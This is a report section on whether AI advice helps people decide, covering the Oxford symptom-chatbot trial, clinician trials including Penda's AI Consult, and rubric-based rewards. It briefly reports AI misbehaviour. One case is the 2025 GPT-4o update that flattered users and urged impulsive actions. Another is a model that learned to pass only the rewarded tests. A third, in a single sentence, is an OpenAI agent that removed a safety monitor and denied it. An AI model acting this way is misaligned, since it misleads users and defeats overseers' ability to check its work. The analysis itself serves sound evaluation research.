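Even this had a drawback on the reading task. The model wasn't rewarded for explaining itself well, and its weak arguments often left evaluators unsure. People under-rely on correct answers they don't trust, so training a model to be useful for decisions would also have to reward explanations that help people recognise when an answer is right. Panels of careful readers are also too expensive for rating answers on a large scale.

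Using careful judgements to check the finished model costs less than using them to train it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a model only with the reward model used to train it, and suggests factual checks or human preferences that played no part in training. The Wen experiment is a reason to include factual checks, because new raters may miss the same errors as the old ones.

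### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These faults matter for decisions because a person who asks whether to act on an impulse may need to hear an objection. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

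OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated the effects of these changes, so how much the buttons contributed is unknown.

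Like the training, the checks before release gave too much weight to users' approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and chose to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for flattery and to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

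Unlike the evaluators in Wen's experiment, whose job was to find out whether an answer was right, OpenAI's users clicked a button in reaction to advice about their own lives. Someone who has just received praise for a bad plan may sincerely approve of the reply, and the thumbs-up is already in the training data by the time the plan fails.

### What developers want from a helpful answer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published descriptions of how their models should behave, and both want their models to do more than win users' approval. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request as well as the request itself. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own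 decisions, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging kinds of dependence they would not endorse on reflection. If these aims conflict, safety and ethics generally come before helpfulness.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should be truthful about what it knows and how sure it is. It can argue for one side if a user asks, but it should not adopt a view just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

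According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, but one that privately decides what they "really" want takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise facts and consequences that might change the person's mind and leave the choice to them. For example, it could suggest that a user might regret sending an angry email.

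This is close to decision usefulness as defined at the start of this report, but difficult cases remain. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard trade-offs. OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. That seems sensible for tone, but it could bring back the original problem if people prefer long, confident answers that are harder to check.

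Evidence that models comply with their developers' written guidelines is limited. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, which should make compliance more likely but doesn't measure it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before it revised the Spec, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering update in 2025.

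In the donation study described earlier, which is closer to everyday advice, ChatGPT-5.5 never challenged anyone's plan outright. The study took place under an earlier version of the Spec, and an adviser doesn't have to dispute a reasonable donation. Still, it suggests a useful test of compliance, which would give a model users whose plans contain a known mistake and count how often the model points out the mistake and how often the users then choose better.

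### Rewarding items on a rubric

Another proposed remedy is to replace a rater's overall preference with points from a rubric. In the toy example, a rubric might give 10 points for the right conclusion and 2 for a clear layout. The plain right answer would earn 10 points and the polished wrong one 2, so training would favour the right answer. The person writing the rubric has to work out the right conclusion only once, and a language model can then grade thousands of replies.

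Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training this way improved a small model's score on HealthBench, the medical test graded with physicians' rubrics, by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall mark from a grading model. This shows only that training on rubrics raises rubric scores, since no patients used the answers to make decisions.

A short list of criteria can be as easy for a model to exploit as a hurried rater. Wen's programming task shows this, because a set of tests works much like a rubric. When the reward covered only the two easiest tests, the model learned to write programs that passed simple checks and failed harder ones. More programs were correct, and evaluators' confidence in them was better justified, when the reward covered all the official tests.

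A complete rubric is much harder to write for advice than for a program. A business owner's question may depend on facts that the rubric's author never considered, and a grading model may accept a false statement that sounds right. Training on rubrics could also reproduce the problems with HealthBench scores, such as the advantage of longer answers. Rubrics work best when their authors know in advance which mistakes would matter, such as a double dose of warfarin.

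## Members of the public asking chatbots what to do about symptoms

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Even an answer that meets every item on a medical rubric helps these users only if they describe their problem fully and understand its main point.

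### Ten scenarios and two questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of how people decide what to do about symptoms. The research team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold and hay fever to pneumonia, gallstones and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

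Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own and chose the healthcare service they needed from five options: looking after themselves at home, a routine appointment with a GP (a family doctor), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Their choice counted as right only if it matched the one the three doctors had unanimously made. They were also asked to name all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, had listed the conditions they would consider, and an answer counted as right if it included any condition on their combined list.

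The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot built on a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which could search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Most participants completed two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

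### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios and both questions directly, with no participant involved. The table compares these results with what happened when people used the same models. The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
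| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

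On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. The rate was lower in conversations because people left out symptoms or the model misinterpreted what they wrote.

The second loss was larger. Roughly half of the participants whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not name one in their final answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

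The control group did better on this question and was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags". One possible reason is that health websites usually have a separate page for each condition, so a reader comparing symptoms sees the name at the top, whereas a chatbot may mention two or three names in passing.

### Naming the illness and choosing what to do

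On their own, the models chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, although they almost always named a relevant condition. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions and the worst at choosing actions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which accepted any condition on a list but only one of the five actions. But the right action often depends on more than the diagnosis. Whether someone with pneumonia needs a hospital or only a GP depends on how ill they are, how fast they are getting worse and what else is wrong with them.

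On average, participants who used a chatbot chose an action about as well as the control group, who used their usual sources, but they named a relevant condition less often. The choice of action matters more for judging how useful the chatbots were, because a patient's treatment depends on reaching the right service. With 600 responses per group, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 6 percentage points between any one model's users and the control group, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

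If every participant had given the model the whole scenario and followed its advice, the share of right actions would have risen from about 43% to 56%. Any further improvement would have required better advice from the models.

All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. This is usually more dangerous than choosing care that is too urgent, because someone who stays at home with bleeding around the brain may die, while someone who sees a GP about a cold only wastes an appointment.

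Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had chosen no better actions and had been worse at naming conditions. Nobody had told them these results. A company that surveyed only its users' satisfaction could have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

### What people and chatbots wrote

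Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see how the information was lost. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, unprompted or in reply to a question from the model.

One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion or reflux, according to AAP, an Australian news agency. Patients can't be expected to know which details matter, and doctors learn to ask for them.

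The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One reply recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", Australia's emergency number.

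Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o and got different advice. One wrote of "a terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark, quiet room, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The other reported the same symptoms but had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting medical help immediately, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

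Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But only the second message said the headache began suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so GPT-4o had some reason to treat it as more urgent. The advice to rest was dangerous even without that detail, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. Asking how the headache began would have given the first person a chance to mention it.

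Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could suggest. Two seemed to judge the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and another noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of kidney stones and steered it to the right conclusion.

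A sample of 30 conversations out of 1,800 can identify kinds of problems but is too small to show how common they are. The true share of incomplete opening messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and gave them to the same three models. In every scenario, each model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly in the trial.

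An exam question skips both of the steps where information was lost in the trial. The question already gives the relevant facts in clear medical language, so the model doesn't need to ask for anything. A marker then grades the answer, and no layperson has to understand it, remember it or decide whether to follow it.

In a test that should be more realistic, the researchers gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models before answering the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real people.

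The simulation also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing an action. Simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's scores. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per model, but the simulation would have given a developer little help in finding dangerous cases.

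One reason is that simulated patients are too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people vary more in what they mention, how they word it and what they take from the reply. A simulated patient is probably also better than most people at summarising a case and remembering a diagnosis from earlier in the conversation.

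Researchers have since tried to make simulated patients less forthcoming. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) included some conversations with a simulated patient who had vomiting or calf pain and answered only what the chatbot asked. The patient also announced unsafe plans at fixed points, so that each chatbot had the same chance to object. This method can show whether a chatbot asks for the facts it needs, which was the first point of failure in the Oxford trial, but not whether a real person would then act on the right suggestion.

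The same weakness could affect training, because developers also use simulated users to train assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that these simulated users are usually language models told to play a role. Training with simulated patients who volunteer everything does little to teach an assistant to ask for missing information.

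### Objections to the trial

The most common objection is that the models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024 and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. A GP on the research team argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

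The objection is weak for medical knowledge, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts. More knowledge could add only about 5 percentage points. The objection is stronger for other skills. A newer model might ask better questions, judge urgency more accurately and end with one clear recommendation, and the trial's results suggest that all three would help. In OpenAI's 2026 comparison, described earlier, GPT-5.5 Instant was better at seeking missing context than the physicians who wrote replies.

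Another objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms such as a headache, and they may not have tried as hard as people who really had them. They also knew only what the scenario told them, so they might not have been able to answer a chatbot's question about exactly where it hurt. Real patients, however, may be frightened or in pain, which could make the conversation harder. The researchers chose written scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk and to give every group the same cases. Because all four groups faced the same artificial situation, the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

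The control group could search the web, which made it harder for the chatbots to show a benefit. This was deliberate, because most people who consider asking a chatbot could use a search engine instead. But it limits the result to people who have good alternatives, such as the NHS website, which is free and written for the public. A chatbot might add more in a country without a similar site. The researchers plan to repeat the study in other countries and languages, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*.

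A repeat would also need to account for AI summaries in search results. Few people saw them when the trial ran in 2024, but they are now common, so many people in a control group would also be reading a language model's answer.

### Tests of newer models

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with a current leading model. It is therefore unknown whether the gap between models' knowledge and their users' decisions has closed, though later studies cover parts of the question.

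One study tested how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026, handles triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that the system was right in 93% of routine cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but in only 48.4% of emergencies and 35.2% of cases that needed no medical care. In the other 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed.

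These results resemble the Oxford finding that models were weak at choosing actions. But Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test was set up like an exam, which made the system choose one of four letters, restricted the knowledge it could use and discouraged it from asking questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the exam format and as messages a patient might write. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the patient-style messages, and forcing the models to choose a letter caused some of the apparent failures.

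A test with a fixed set of options can also mark a poor answer as correct. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed a reply where the model had chosen the officially correct level of care. The clinician thought it was too soon to choose, because only time would show whether the symptoms were subsiding. In practice, the most useful advice might be to wait a few hours and watch for particular changes.

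These results suggest that exam-style tests can understate how well newer models choose an action. But none of the tests involved members of the public, so they don't show what a worried person would do after reading the reply.

A much larger trial with people, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, finished in July 2025. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants and 48 scenarios but gives no results. Participants first answered without help, then answered again using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. Comparing the two answers can show whether people abandoned a right choice or corrected a wrong one, which the Oxford design could not show.

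However, the rules for excluding participants could distort the comparison. The researchers dropped people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the chatbot group who finished in under six minutes. This could remove more hasty participants from the chatbot group and make the chatbot look better. They also dropped people who answered "don't know", although the film experiments described earlier found that access to AI greatly reduces how often people say this.

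### Chatbots that ask questions first

The Oxford transcripts suggest that chatbots could improve by asking about missing details before giving advice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes several versions of a Google chatbot, "Wayfinding AI", designed to do this. In a first study with ten people, the chatbot asked only questions for four turns before giving an answer. All ten responded to its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately.

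The next version asked questions within long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. The others often didn't notice the questions or thought they were optional. One person took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". A chatbot can therefore ask the right question and not get the information. This is more likely with longer answers, which people say they value.

The designers then put the questions in one column and the answer in another. In the final study, 130 people tried this version and an ordinary chatbot on their own health questions. The new version's first replies included a specific question 87.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary chatbot. When people asked about the cause of a symptom, their conversations averaged about five turns with the new version and 3.3 with the ordinary one.

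People found the version that asked questions more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference when asked which chatbot they would choose for a future question. These are satisfaction ratings, and nobody checked whether people went on to seek the right care. The design addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial, but its effect on the second is unknown.

Google has also tested a chatbot that takes medical histories from real patients. Ninety-eight patients at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before an appointment, and its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well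 News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and the patients had already decided to see a doctor, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would help people make that decision.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients who had already decided to seek care. Some of them used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The trial measured the length of consultations, how well care was coordinated and how easily patients and doctors communicated.

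Symptom checkers, which predate chatbots based on language models, typically ask a structured series of questions and then recommend a level of care. People don't have to guess which symptoms to mention, but the accuracy of the advice varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that these tools recommended the right level of care in 11.5% to about 90% of cases.

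Some evidence suggests that a good tool of this kind can improve decisions. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at what patients intended to do and what care they received. After using an AI symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. This is closer to the outcome that matters than anything the scenario studies measured. But a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because some patients might have changed their minds anyway as their symptoms developed.

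*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares a structured questionnaire with a language model conversation on Symptomate, a public website where people could choose either one. The study covers 116,890 completed symptom checks from 2025 and records what people said they would do next. Because people chose the version themselves, those who chatted may have differed in age, symptoms or worry from those who used the questionnaire. Randomly assigning visitors to one version and following up on the care they received would give a much clearer comparison.

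## Doctors deciding with a language model

The most direct evidence on clinicians using a language model comes from a trial with nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. The model's advice improved clinicians' notes, but the trial did not show that it improved patients' health. Doctors might be expected to make better use of a model than the members of the public in the Oxford trial, who left out symptoms and overlooked good suggestions, because doctors know which details matter and can judge a proposed diagnosis. Smaller trials with written cases help explain why good advice can have so little effect.

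### Diagnosis and management on paper

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

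For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one. They then named the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part, so the score measured reasoning as well as the final answer.

Management means deciding what to do for a patient, including which tests to order, which treatment to start and when to wait. The right choice often depends on circumstances. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), the preprint of Goh and colleagues' other trial, gives the example of a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung, found by chance on a scan. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may be enough for someone with a short life expectancy.

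The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), reports results for 92 doctors and five cases. The doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers when new information appeared.

| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Doctors who also had GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
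| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Gain from access to GPT-4 (plausible range) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Change in time per case (plausible range) | 82 seconds less (195 less to 31 more) | 119 seconds more (17 to 221 more) |

The gains and time differences adjust for variation between doctors and cases, so they don't exactly match the raw figures. GPT-4 alone beat doctors with their usual resources by about 16 points on diagnosis and 7 on management. Giving doctors GPT-4 closed about an eighth of that gap on diagnosis and nearly nine-tenths on management. These fractions are rough because the researchers ran the model only three times on the diagnosis cases and five times on the management cases.

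### How a management answer was graded

For each management case, five experts agreed on a rubric that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. A score of 40% therefore means that a doctor covered 40% of a very thorough list, which is not a fail.

The trial's supplement prints one case in full. A 72-year-old woman is recovering from gallbladder surgery when her heart monitor picks up short spells of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Four days after the operation she has a spell lasting two hours. The rubric has 23 points, including nine for whether she should start an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, and what should influence the decision:

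| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Yes, start the drug | 2 |
| Mentions the patient's preferences or tolerance of risk | 2 |
| Names a standard score for stroke risk | 2 |
| Mentions other factors, such as a bleeding-risk score or the length of the episodes | up to 3 |

One doctor earned 21 of the 23 points by recommending the drug and discussing the patient's stroke risk, bleeding risk, wishes and ability to pay. Another, who advised against the drug for now and listed general factors such as "activity level", earned 8.

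GPT-4's own answer to the case shows a weakness of the rubric. When the researchers asked whether to start the drug, GPT-4 replied that it was hard to make a definite recommendation without more information. It still named both risk scores and the length and frequency of the episodes, which would earn about 5 of the 9 points under the printed rubric. A doctor would have received a good list of considerations but no decision. The answer also referred to mild kidney disease, which the case doesn't mention, and graders didn't deduct points for wrong statements.

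Longer answers tended to score higher. After adjusting for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 6.7. The researchers also judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. GPT-4 therefore helped doctors write more complete plans, but there is no sign that the plans were safer.

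### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), changes how the disappointing diagnosis result should be read. It reused Goh's diagnosis cases and scoring with a customised version of GPT-4. The model was instructed to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then compare the two analyses, mark where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before forming their own, and 43 wrote down their own answers first.

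Those 43 doctors averaged 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. The doctors who saw it first averaged 85%, close to the model's own 87%. Doctors who see GPT-4's analysis can therefore close most of the gap between their scores and the model's on diagnosis too.

Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system, since GPT-4 alone had done about as well in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but the new trial had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot. The doctors were also more used to AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from the doctors looking at the case again.

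The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16.

One likely reason is that the model's second opinions were not independent. Doctors who went first pasted their diagnoses into the chat, and the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's analysis was meant to be separate but included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Hiding the doctor's answer from the model until it had finished its own analysis would probably fix this.

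### A background check on clinical notes

Timing is harder to control in a clinic, where advice may appear after the patient has left the room. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who work without a doctor beside them after three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Michigan Public (2026) describes one officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart. Njeri credits Penda's tool, AI Consult, with helping to catch "something I would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed that the baby had a heart defect.

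Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how the tool works. Officers type their notes into an electronic record. Whenever they finish a section, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, and move to the next, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

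- **Green** appears as a tick and means the model found no problem.
- **Yellow** appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when officers asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking while an officer was still writing was no better, because the model commented on unfinished notes.

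Early versions of the tool raised red alerts for so many missing details of a patient's history that officers might have begun to ignore them. Penda made that rule more lenient but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. It also chose GPT-4o over models that reason for longer, because a better answer would be useless if it came after the officer had moved on.

### Persuading clinicians to act on alerts

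In January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts they would have received but didn't show them. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

Penda responded by appointing a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others and discussing real cases in which an alert had improved care. It also sent officers their rates of unresolved alerts and their rank among their peers. Coaches asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient left to collect medicine. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

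Independent doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits. The error rates below are estimates calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 17% | 32% |
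| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% | 13% |

The larger reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors suggest that coaching helped. But Penda also made the software faster during the first month, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35%.

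Even after coaching, the doctors who rated the notes found a treatment error in about half of the visits. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 22–29% of the way from chance to perfect. That makes the exact error rates doubtful, but it shouldn't favour either group. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want a separate trial.

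### Better notes and patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, although some of the researchers worked for Penda. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days.

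The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered patients who returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

In these raw figures, the group without the tool did slightly better, but the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to 1 more, so a modest benefit is possible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

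The notes improved with AI Consult. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% greater with the tool. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with this result. But the notes are only indirect evidence of what officers decided, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. That would make a note more complete even if the patient received the same care.

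Other factors could also explain why better notes did not lead to better health. Only about 20 in 1,000 patients in each group had a treatment failure, so even perfect care could not have prevented more than that. Some benefits, such as those of finding high blood pressure early, would take years to appear, but there was no sign that the tool helped officers find more cases. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

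The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Its designers had planned for treatment failure to fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. In the earlier study, Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians used AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could also be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

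A small benefit might still be worth paying for. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient. If it prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, it costs $8 per failure prevented, not counting software and staff. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient.

### Deliberately wrong advice

The panel in Kenya judged about 4% of a sample of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Researchers have planted errors to find out what doctors do with such advice.

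*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

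Doctors who received language model recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received recommendations without errors. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. The effect on the affected cases was probably larger than these averages show, because the other three cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

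Doctors given wrong advice did 28 points worse than the comparison group. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes that group as unassisted, but according to the preprint, it received correct recommendations. The difference therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. Separating the two effects would require a third group working without AI.

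The course didn't make doctors immune. It may have protected them somewhat, but the trial can't show how much because every doctor had taken it. There is also little evidence on whether experience protects doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions harmed experienced readers, though less than inexperienced ones. The suggestions came from a simulated AI system, not a language model. In Everett's trial, years of experience made no difference to scores, but the researchers had not planted errors.

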